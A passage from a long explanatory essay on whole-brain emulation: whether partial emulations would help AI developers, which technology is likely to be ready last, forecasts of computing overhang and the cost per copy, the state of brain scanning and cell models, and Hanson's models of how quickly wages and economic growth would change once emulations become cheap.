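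A team with some of the pieces will want to fill the gaps, most obviously by using machine learning to train the missing parts until the whole performs well. But many rules would make a network learn, and human neurons follow only a few of them, so it is easier to find a rule that works than the right human one. Each gap filled this way would make the model more capable without making it much more human. AI companies could do the same with any published piece, and they have more people and computers. The author doubts that a project this large could keep its results secret, or that it could succeed by copying alone, without modelling small parts to check its methods. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem is harmful, and solving nearly all of it is good.

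The broad definition makes the first half of this argument almost certainly true, since somebody will model one neuron accurately before modelling 86 billion. But it weakens the second half, because a good model of one neuron may be useless to an AI company. The timing depends on whether the useful pieces come early, and the replies to the post were mostly about this.

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who accepted the main conclusion about projects aimed at full human emulation, but doubted that mapping the brain's wiring would help AI much. The commenter argued that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that a wiring diagram mostly records what an animal has learned, with little information about the algorithm itself. Scientists have already published thousands of studies of cortical circuits, so anything dangerous in them is largely public. The deep brain,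 by contrast, has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons behind drives such as loneliness, and researchers carefully characterise only about ten of these groups a year. More wiring data would help there, and might teach AI developers about human motives without making their systems cleverer.

Another commenter thought AI companies didn't need help from brains, since they were improving their systems quickly without it. The author answered that this undercuts the reason for wanting an emulation. If a human emulation could do something important that existing AI could not, researchers must have got that ability into a computer at some point before the emulation was finished, and others could copy it from there. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the ability would appear in a part that others could detach and use, and not only when the whole brain ran together.

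### Learning from tangled code

Hanson has long doubted that AI researchers would learn much from emulated brains. Critics had told him that once emulations existed, researchers could inspect their circuits, experiment on them, and soon design something better. He replied that programmers find it very hard to learn how to write software by reading other people's tangled code, especially machine code without the programmers' notes, and brains come without notes too. He doubted that access to emulations would speed up AI progress by even a factor of two relative to progress elsewhere. If he is right, partial emulations should help even less than complete ones.

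Current AI gives Hanson some support. A commenter on the 2026 post observed that engineers can already record every activation inside a language model, but this has not led them to a theory of intelligence. Hanson predicted much less well how fast AI would advance without drawing on the brain. He expected that, at past rates, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, and recent progress has made that estimate look far too long.

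His comparison also leaves out that programmers often reuse code they don't understand. A developer who can't follow a routine can still paste it into a new program and see whether the program runs better. The post's author worries that somebody might do the same with an emulated mouse, multiplying its cortex many times over and training the result. Whether this would work depends on how cleanly a piece of brain can be separated from the rest. Tangled code is usually hard to separate because each routine relies on quirks of the others. The cortex may be easier to reuse than most tangled code if its structure is as repetitive as supposed in the detailed reply.

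History suggests that few ideas pass from neuroscience to AI. The memo reviews major advances in deep learning, the kind of AI based on large neural networks, and finds that neuroscience contributed little to most of them. One supposed success is temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the errors in its own predictions. Its inventors drew on behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a similar signal in the brain nearly a decade later. The memo's central estimate is that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, so it would bring advanced AI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days, or less than a day.

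However, the calculation spreads the benefit evenly over all research, and discoveries may come unevenly. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a fundamental discovery that advances AI by five years, for an expected gain of one year per decade, but calls this generous. The post acknowledges that little has passed from brains to AI so far, and attributes this to the slow progress of neuroscience. The post and the memo are compatible, because an ordinary grant for brain research probably has almost no effect on AI, while a project that had nearly emulated a human might have a large one, if AI had not already surpassed what could be learned from the brain.

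### When partial emulations would change the outcome

Partial emulations would smooth the change if they did paid work before complete emulations existed, and did more of it each year. Short-lived or slightly abnormal emulations could do this, starting with jobs that need little background. They would have to cost about as much as the people they replaced, and there would have to be no cheaper AI doing the same jobs. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because partial emulations are best at short tasks that draw on existing knowledge, and language models are already good at those. The post likewise predicts that an emulation lasting a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model.

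The arrival would still be sudden in the situation Christiano described, with good scanners, cheap computing and poor understanding of the brain. Hospitals and laboratories might still buy partial emulations, but those sales would bring the jump sooner without making it more gradual. The same poor understanding that makes a jump possible would also keep AI companies from using the brain's methods. This would protect emulation from being overtaken by AI that borrows from the brain, but not by AI that doesn't need to.

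Full emulation could become economically irrelevant even if it works. AI companies might get the brain's useful algorithms first, as the post predicts, or they might do without them, which is closer to what has happened so far. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* hypothesizes that human emulation would hardly last as a distinct stage, because something more productive would become available almost immediately. An employer who could edit an emulated accountant would have little reason to keep its capacity to get bored or miss its children, and after enough editing it would no longer be an emulation of anyone.

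Of these outcomes, irrelevance looks the most likely, because it requires only that AI keep improving by its present methods. According to the memo, emulations would then be worth running only where a buyer needs a specific person, with their identity, values or way of reflecting. A family might pay for that, but such demand would not set the price of labour.

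## Does it matter which technology is ready last?

An emulation can't work until scanning, cell models and computing are all ready, and by the time the last one is ready, the other two may have been ready for decades. If computing has been getting cheaper during that time, the first working emulation will also be cheap to copy. Writers on emulation call the stock of cheap computing that exists at that point a computing overhang, and it would let many copies run at once. The larger the overhang, the sooner working emulations would threaten wages.

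### The three orders

In their 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky considered what would happen if each technology came last. If computing comes last, laboratories will already have good scans and good cell models, but a large enough computer will be very expensive, so whoever first pays for one will get only a handful of copies. The copies might also be slow. An audience member asked whether rivals could catch up with a team whose artificial brain ran at a billionth of human speed. They could, because that brain would need about 32 years for one second of human thought. Yudkowsky answered that the first emulation might run a thousand times slower than a person or a thousand times faster, depending on what computing cost when the scanners became good enough.

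Hanson was not very worried about scanning being the last technology to be ready, because "you'd have a big consortium get together to do the last scan" once it was cheap enough. He presumably reasoned that scanning is mostly a matter of scale. Anyone can roughly estimate how far there is to go by multiplying the volume of a brain by the cost of scanning a cubic millimetre, so governments and companies can pool their money and agree on terms beforehand. The economic effect might still be large, since computing could be cheap by then, but it would not be a surprise.

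Hanson thought the change would be more disruptive if the cell models were ready last, because nobody can say when they will be finished. Yudkowsky suggested that the final step would be even worse if good scans already existed, and Hanson agreed. Because a missing rule is only information, a laboratory could apply it to every suitable scan in storage within days of its discovery, whereas microscopes and data centres take months or years to build.

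It is unclear which order Hanson expected. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he said, according to the transcript, "I actually think that's relatively unlikely, that the computing will still be expensive". He may have meant that an overhang was unlikely because computing would still be expensive, or that expensive computing was itself unlikely. Yudkowsky's next remark, that there would at least not be many emulations very quickly, fits the first reading, as does Hanson's 2008 blog post, in which investors expect the first emulations to be very expensive. But Hanson starts his 1994 essay by imagining that computers as powerful as a brain arrive before good cell models do.

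Computing also doesn't become ready on a single date, because an emulation may be affordable to demonstrate long before it is cheap enough to employ. So the first demonstration could come as soon as cell models are ready, with emulations still too expensive to employ until computing gets cheaper.

### Expectations would move before wages

When the first emulation is expensive, people learn that emulation works long before anyone loses a job to it. The economist James Miller worked through this case in "Billion Dollar Bots", a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He noted that better software needs less hardware and that a team can rent hardware instead of buying it. If a thousand hours were enough to prove that an emulation worked, a team could rent roughly $3 billion worth of computers for that long for $300 million. Rich people and firms might do this at a loss for the prestige,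 even if the emulation took ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

From then on, Miller argued, everyone would expect emulations to become cheap within their lifetimes, and this expectation would change the world years before emulations dominated the economy. He thought governments would spend trillions trying to get there first. Hanson objected that nobody need treat it as a race. Even without one, self-interest would be enough to change a good deal. A student who expected emulated lawyers in fifteen years might hesitate to start a law degree that takes ten years to pay off, and shares in chipmakers could jump on the morning of the announcement. Stock prices might therefore change suddenly while salaries had barely moved. The extra investment would probably shorten the wait for cheap emulations, though a rush to buy chips could also raise chip prices for a while.

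Hanson thought an emulation project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but he doubted that any investors able to direct that much money would believe in it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try, even if they thought the first emulations would be very expensive. If the scans and cell models were already good enough, somebody would discover this using the computers then available, which would keep any overhang small. If every attempt failed for lack of a cell model, most projects would go bankrupt within a decade, as Hanson expected anyway, and the overhang would grow as chips kept getting cheaper.

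### Why delay could make the change more sudden

Governments that feared emulation might ban or delay it. Hanson argued in 1994 that this would make the eventual change more sudden, because computing would keep improving in the meantime. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a twenty-year delay makes the first emulation about a thousand times cheaper.

Hanson also thought delay would make the outcome more unequal. With very cheap hardware, the first people scanned could run fast from the start and gain a great deal of experience before anyone else was scanned. Employers would also know these first people were reliable. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might then fill nearly every job. He concluded that anyone worried about fairness should want emulation research to go faster.

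The argument works only if the delay doesn't slow progress in computing. Hanson noted that postponing nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would probably have the opposite effect, since ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up. Similarly, emulations could have less left to change if other AI took over most skilled work during the delay. A government might also use the time to prepare, for example by helping people own shares in whatever replaces them. Hanson's claim is therefore strong for the price of the first copies but weaker for the size of the shock.

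Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations could then exist at the start. That would mean finishing the cell models last, which Hanson considered the most disruptive order.

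The two views are compatible because they concern different dangers. If the cell models come last, the date when emulation arrives is hard to predict, but a large library of scans makes it less likely that copies of a few dozen people will do all the work. A government that paid for scans early would get a wider variety of emulated people but less warning of when they would arrive.

Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of processors can keep control of them, but its arrival is more likely to upset the balance between states if thieves can easily take computing time. An overhang would make this worse, because many machines would already be able to run a stolen copy.

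### Sandberg's forecast of 2014

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, put probabilities on the three orders. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and does this many times over, in this case 100,000. In each run, emulation arrives on the latest of three dates:

T(emulation) = max[T(computing), T(scanning), T(neuroscience)]

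To estimate when the hardware would be ready, Sandberg drew the emulation's level of detail at random from a distribution centred on detailed models of neurons' electrical activity, and calculated the computing power C it would need. He then drew a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. If M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, the hardware is ready when M(t) × B = C. He fitted M(t) to historical data with an S-shaped curve, so progress eventually levels off.

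The other two dates relied more on judgement. Sandberg assumed that large-scale scanning research would start within the following thirty years and take about ten years to succeed, with a standard deviation of ten years. He assumed that neuroscience research, which includes the cell models, would start at the same time, but he gave it a standard deviation of thirty years because he found it the hardest part to estimate.

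Among the runs that succeeded, half reached emulation before 2064, and the middle half reached it between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% reached it before 2040. Computing was the last technology to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became good enough for emulation.

How often each technology came last depended heavily on how Sandberg projected the price of computing. With an older set of data, neuroscience came last in 51% of cases and computing in only 32%. When he replaced the S-shaped curve with steady exponential growth, computing was generally last and the median date moved to 2115. The date was later because his fitted exponential curve followed the long-run trend and missed a speed-up after 2000.

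Sandberg also measured the overhang, which he called "overshoot". He defined it as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day emulation arrived, and took one per million dollars as roughly the point where they could compete with people. If computing came last, overshoot was always between 0.001 and 1, because the project had just spent its whole budget on a single copy. If scanning or neuroscience came last, overshoot had no such limit. The most common results were below 1,000, but the top quarter started at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16, which is more than a million emulations for every person on Earth. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, which occurred when the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came late.

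The amount of warning would also depend on which technology was ready last. If computing was last, emulated animals would show that the method worked years before anyone could afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience was last, the breakthrough could come while "society at large regards the field as having made no progress". If scanning was last, Sandberg thought a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

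He described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses, so the percentages deserve little weight. The size of the overshoots is more informative, because it follows from simple arithmetic. If the cost of computing halves every two years and the last of the other technologies arrives ten years after the computing is ready, copies will be 32 times cheaper than if there had been no gap. After a thirty-year gap, they will be about 33,000 times cheaper. Nobody can predict to within ten years when the cell models will be ready, so the size of the overhang is uncertain by more than a factor of 32.

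### How far scanning has come

Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. As of September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues counted about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. Researchers had finished diagrams for adult fruit flies of both sexes, whose brains have about 140,000 neurons, and had imaged whole brains of young zebrafish but were still correcting the tracing. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece was about the same size. Experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, spending more than three and a half hours on each.

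Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system, in 1986, and costs about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that to map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to be $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

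Until recently, most of the cost of mapping a brain was paying people to check the work of tracing software. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts human checking about eightyfold, which would reduce the cost of checking to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, is developing protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, so that software is less likely to confuse neighbouring cells. Schons now sees a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

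Scanning speed is the larger obstacle for a human brain. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. One team used it to record a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, and at that rate a single microscope would need about 900,000 years for a human brain. Another microscope that Zanichelli and colleagues describe records about 56 times as many points per second, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. If engineers could reach that speed at the finer resolution, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion.

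This supports Hanson's view that scanning would be foreseeable, since the remaining gap can be measured by the number of microscopes still needed. But the cost is still very uncertain. Schons scales up from the mouse at current equipment prices and estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each one after that. A government could plan for either sum, though the projects would differ.

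A scan might also record the wrong things. Most existing diagrams contain little of the chemistry that an emulation may need, and because scanning destroys the brain, a team that later discovered it needed more data could not scan the same brain again. This weakens the case for Yudkowsky's worry about a library of scans that all start working on the same day. Scans made before good cell models exist may turn out to be useless, in which case teams would need years of new scanning after the last cell model was finished.

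### How far cell models have come

Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't emulate a worm faithfully, so a wiring diagram is probably not enough. Schons attributes much of the difficulty to missing recordings. To set the numbers in a cell model, researchers need to see what each neuron does in a living animal, and the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body into shapes that current software can't track. A worm may therefore be harder to record than some animals with far more neurons, and failure with worms is weaker evidence against emulation than it seems.

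The results from flies are more encouraging. The 2024 whole-brain model from Philip Shiu's group, which predicted feeding and grooming, covers more than 127,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It uses a real fly's wiring diagram, models every neuron in the same simple way, and has only one adjustable number, the strength of a single synapse. The group set that number so that a sugar signal produced the right response in one neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. They then tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct. Short reflexes therefore seem to depend mostly on the wiring, and crude cell models are good enough for predicting them.

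However, each neuron in the model stays silent until something stimulates it, whereas a real fly's brain is active all the time. The model also largely omits neuromodulators, as most brain models do. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron at even its resting level of activity.

Researchers can at least measure progress in small animals. In ZAPBench, a test published in 2025, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and has to predict the next thirty. If scores on tests like this rose steadily, the arrival of working cell models would be less of a surprise than Hanson feared. But a good score doesn't prove that a model has the right rules, because different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce much the same activity. An emulation could match every recording a team had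 and still go wrong in a situation nobody had recorded.

More money may not make it possible to record every neuron in a mouse brain. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the outer millimetre or so, and no foreseeable technology will record all 70 million at once. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then use that to infer what nobody can record in larger animals. There is some evidence that this could work. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But existing models of the mouse brain cover only single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons.

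The largest simulations of the human brain are mainly tests of computers. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team had no wiring diagram of a human brain, so it estimated the connections from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show a cell.

The rules for learning are the least developed of all. To see how a synapse changes over a week, a researcher would need to examine it at the start and the end, but the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue the first time. This makes cell models, and the learning rules in particular, the scientific requirement most likely to be finished last and the one whose completion date is hardest to predict.

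An emulated mouse that learned its way around a maze and remembered it a month later would therefore be an important warning. Sandberg associated emulated animals with the case where computing is ready last, but they would give some warning in this case too. Researchers will almost certainly test their learning rules on mice before people. How much warning this gives depends on how similar mouse and human neurons are. If the same rules worked in both, the remaining delay would be the time it took to scan a human and check the result.

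### What one copy would cost

Computers probably already have enough memory to hold a human emulation. A model with learning rules may need 3 to 5 petabytes (3 to 5 million gigabytes) of fast memory, and El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 5.4 petabytes. The computing power needed to run an emulation is usually counted in Nvidia H100 AI chips. One emulation might need 10,000 to 40,000 of them, which at $2 an hour each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

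The emulation needs this many chips mainly to store the model, which leaves some processing power to spare. The same chips could run it at up to about five times human speed for no extra money. Up to that speed, Hanson's assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed would not hold. At five times human speed, each subjective hour costs $4,000 to $16,000, which is 80 to 320 times an hourly wage of $50. If costs halved every two years, emulations would match that wage in about 13 to 17 years. At ordinary human speed, each hour would cost 400 to 1,600 times the wage, and matching it would take about 17 to 21 years.

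The halving time is itself a guess. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak processing power of hardware has improved about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read their memory has improved only 1.6-fold and the links between chips 1.4-fold. Brain models depend heavily on the two that have improved more slowly. These are trends in performance, not price, but the table shows how much it would matter which trend the cost of an emulation followed.

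| Fall in cost every two years | Years from $4,000 to $50 | Years from $16,000 to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (processing) | 8 | 11 |
| 2-fold (the halving assumed above) | 13 | 17 |
| 1.6-fold (reading memory) | 19 | 25 |
| 1.4-fold (links between chips) | 26 | 34 |

Better software could close the gap sooner, and Hanson thought the first several orders of magnitude in savings would come easily. But the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips already includes some of the obvious savings, such as updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which may save a factor of 10 to 50.

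The cost could just as easily be higher. The estimate divides each neuron into five sections, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a realistic model might need hundreds. If that made an emulation a hundred times more expensive, it would add about thirteen years to the wait at the halving rate. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much detail matters, and no experiment has narrowed it much.

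On these figures, Miller's thousand-hour demonstration would cost $20 million to $80 million in rented chips, well under the $300 million he imagined. So a lack of computing power no longer prevents a first human emulation, unless emulating a brain takes far more detail than most models include. But there would still be too little computing power for emulations to take many jobs. AI 2027, published in 2025, forecasts that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If all of them ran emulations at five times human speed, there would be 1,000 to 4,000 emulations, doing as much thinking as 5,000 to 20,000 people. With 1% of the chips, there would be 10 to 40 emulations.

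If the first emulation instead cost $1 an hour, it would need only half an H100 at $2 an hour per chip. The same 40 million chips could then run 80 million emulations, and 1% of the chips could run 800,000. Each emulation would cost one-fiftieth of the $50 wage from the day it first worked. A firm spending $1 million an hour would get a million workers, compared with the work of 60 to 250 people at today's estimated cost.

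### Which case do the likely dates point to?

Schons expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, with very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the end of the century. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if" and puts it a few decades away. The two forecasts are not independent, because a scientist from the institute helped write the 2025 report that Schons also worked on.

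The cost of computing would be the main obstacle to employing emulations today, but it may well not be by the time one works. If an hour of an emulation's thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000 today and the cost halves every two years, it will be $2 to $8 by 2048. Even if it falls only as fast as the cost of reading memory, it will be about $23 to $91, which is close to an ordinary skilled wage. The later the first working emulation arrives, the larger the overhang will be, unless progress in chips slows down or the brain turns out to need simulating in much more detail.

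The change might start more gently if the first human emulations were generic. Schons thinks they would be, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains to build them. Such an emulation might behave like a person without being anyone in particular, and without the memories of a trained accountant or plumber. Its owner would have to teach it a trade, if it could learn, or wait until someone could emulate a person who already had one. The public would have seen a human emulation before employers could hire a skilled one, but the extra years would make the first skilled emulation cheaper to copy.

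## How fast would the economy change once emulations undercut human workers?

After an emulated accountant became cheaper per hour than a human one, somebody would still have to pay for copies, find them jobs and persuade clients to use them before wages fell. The speed of the change would depend on how long those steps took.

### From one cheap copy to lower wages

Hanson worked through the steps in 1994 using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She doesn't particularly want more people like herself, but a lender offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her job, her spouse or her possessions, and it would owe the lender for its hardware. She would probably agree if the copy could cover its costs, repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The lender also benefits, since the copy can start earning at once.

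Lenders can repeat the offer as long as a new copy would earn more than it needs. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay a little, until she would no longer agree to another. Hanson argues that even if most emulated lawyers refused from the start, a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Pay then falls close to the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept, provided the willing ones are too numerous to band together and keep it high. The world ends up with more contract lawyers, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the humans who used to do the work have lost it.

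Pay can't stay below the cost of running a copy, since copies that can't pay for their hardware would stop working. But that cost falls whenever computing gets cheaper, while the cost of a human's food and rent does not. Hanson therefore expected human pay to fall below what a person can live on in any trade that emulations could do well.

Trades without an emulated expert would take longer to change. If a trade paid more than a copy's expenses, including training, lenders would fund a copy to learn it. Hanson expected programmers to lose work before janitors, because the first emulations would lack good bodies.

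Pay might stay above running costs for a while where training was expensive. A family of copies that had spent years mastering a rare speciality could limit its numbers and charge more, as software companies do. This advantage might not last. In the posts around *Emulations Go Foom*, Shulman pointed out that lenders would fund one copy's retraining whenever the market changed, and that the better-trained version could then outbid its older copies for hardware, replacing them much as emulations had replaced human workers.

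### Who would gain and who would lose

Total output would rise, since the economy would have many more workers and they would cost less. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, according to Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. Most people would lose their main source of income and have to live on what they owned or were given. The gains would go first to the owners of land, chips, power stations and firms that lend to emulations, and to customers, who would pay less for legal advice or accounting.

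A small investment could be enough to retire on if the economy grew very fast. A person with $1,000 in shares that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would have about $4 million after a year. If the economy doubled every year, they would have only $32,000 after five years. Somebody with no shares would have nothing either way. A worker who loses a salary in the first year may also have to sell shares to pay the mortgage before the shares have grown.

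Hanson suggested that people prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He admitted that tax laws encourage people to keep their savings in a house, and that many who could spread their risks would not do so and would later ask politicians for help. In that case, he preferred to tax emulations and compensate the losers rather than ban copies, though he noted that each copy might be much poorer than the humans who received the money. Shulman pointed out that if a government shared income equally among humans and a vastly larger number of emulations, the human share might be too small to live on. Most people could therefore end up worse off even if total wealth rose enormously, depending on who owns the assets and whom the law includes when dividing income.

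### How quickly the copies could multiply

A simple calculation shows why the price of hardware matters so much. Suppose each emulation spends everything it earns, after running costs, on hardware for more copies. The number of emulations then doubles in

T = ln 2 × C / E

where C is the cost of hardware for one emulation, E is its net earnings in a year, and ln 2 is about 0.69. With net earnings of $50,000, the doubling time is about eight months if the hardware costs $50,000, and 25 days if it costs $5,000. Both prices are far below today's.

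| Net earnings per year | Doubling time with $50,000 hardware | Doubling time with $5,000 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 8 months | 25 days |
| $25,000 | 17 months | 51 days |
| $5,000 | 7 years | 8 months |
| $1,000 | 35 years | 3.5 years |

Copying would slow down over time, because new copies push down the pay that funds the next ones. Suppose an emulation runs on $5,000 of hardware, earns $60,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run, and that pay falls by 20% each time the number of emulations doubles. The first doubling takes 29 days, and the first four take about six months in total. The seventh takes nearly eleven months and the eighth more than five years. By the end of the eighth, there are about 256 times as many emulations as at the start, and pay has fallen almost to the $10,000 running cost, which leaves hardly anything to reinvest. If emulations began as 1% of a profession,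 they would have taken over most of it long before then.

After that, growth depends on how fast hardware and running costs fall, or on emulations finding new work. The calculation also assumes that owners reinvest everything. In an ordinary economy they would spend much of their income, but Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that very high returns would change this. At ordinary returns, people's impatience to consume limits investment. In a much faster mode of growth, lenders who could double their money in a month, for example, would have good reason to postpone spending it, so the limit would be the world's total wealth.

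### Hanson's model of a whole economy

Emulations would need offices, machines and electricity as well as processors, so their numbers could grow much faster than output. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added machine workers to a standard economic model to estimate how fast output itself would grow:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Hanson splits labour into human workers, H, and machines that can fully replace them, U, so that L = H + U. An emulated accountant belongs in U because it competes with human accountants, unlike a laptop, which belongs in M and makes them more productive.

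While machine workers cost more than humans, nobody buys them, and human wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors keep adding them until they are no more profitable than any other investment. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Output grows faster, partly because the workforce no longer depends on how quickly people have children, and partly because cheaper computing now lowers the cost of all labour as well as that of ordinary computers, which are a small part of the economy.

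Hanson chose figures that he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, general technology improving by 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months. Raising the exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Fairly small changes in the assumptions therefore change the doubling time several-fold, though growth in all the cases with machine workers is much faster than any on record for the world economy.

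In that version of the model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also tried a version in which they take over one type of job after another, starting where humans have the smallest advantage. He assumed that, with jobs ranked by human advantage, the advantage was three times greater three-quarters of the way up the ranking than a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year.

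The equations also imply that human wages would fall by about a quarter over those four years. Wages depend on output per person multiplied by the share of job types that humans still do, and while output per person roughly doubles, that share falls from 75% to 25%. Voters who judged the economy only by its booming national income would miss this deep slump in pay.

Emulations might take over faster than this. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares machine ability to a rising sea and jobs to land at different heights. The sea usually covers a little land at a time, but a wide plateau would flood all at once. He expects emulations to take over many jobs at once in this way because they would have roughly human abilities in most jobs. If the human advantage differed by a factor of 1.5 instead of three, and output grew at the same rate, the four years would shrink to a little under three.

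Hanson assumed that new capital appears instantly and never wears out, which makes his forecast too fast. He also assumed that technology would keep improving at its old rate even as the economy boomed, which may make it too slow. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more recent series of posts on how fast a fully automated economy could grow, reaches similar figures by a different method, using data on what each American industry buys from the others. With present production methods, the economy could double in about a year if output were concentrated in the industries needed to build more capacity, or in about two years at moderate rates of saving. This calculation allows for construction delays and for resources running down, so Hanson's estimate of 18 months does not depend entirely on his assumption that new capital appears instantly.

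### What past growth eras suggest

Hanson based his forecasts that the economy would double within weeks on history. He divides the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Approximate doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | not given |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60-fold |

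Each change of era also took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if another change followed this pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. If the change began as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. Kling (2008), an economist who doubts that emulation is possible, explained that a monthly doubling means producing twice as many real goods and services, not just trading at higher prices.

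Hanson connects the pattern to emulation through the scarcity of human time. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a very large improvement in one of them would barely affect total growth. But labour goes into everything, so a cheap replacement for workers is a plausible cause of a new era, if one is coming.

The article's figures are not quite consistent. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by its speed-ups of 60 and 250 gives three months and about three weeks. The shorter times in the article probably come from an earlier paper. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to a history of world output. In his preferred model, the industrial era's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world is still partway through a slow change from farming. Applying past speed-ups to 6.3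 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The second model, a sum of four exponential curves, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It gave possible doubling times for the next era of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Depending on the model, the same history therefore gives a doubling time of nine days or of four years. Hanson also checked what each model would have forecast from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth and his preferred model forecast 22-fold.

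Events since then have also counted against the preferred model. It predicted that the economy would cross over from the old growth mode to the new one in 2020. At the crossover, the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, a little under 6% a year and rising. World growth since 2020 has been nearer 3%.

The early data are also very sparse. Only two of the series' 54 points come from before 10,000 BC, and they provide nearly all the evidence about how fast the hunting economy grew. For most of history, the output figures are really population estimates. If the farming economy doubled every 900 years, an estimate for the year 1 that was off by a factor of two would be off by 900 years of growth.

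Even with perfect data, there would be only two changes of era to generalise from. The pattern cannot show whether a third is coming. Growth might accelerate again, continue as it is or decline, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* considers all three possibilities. History does give a reason not to dismiss fast growth as absurd. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* makes this case, arguing that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out a future increase, but it acknowledges that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything observed.

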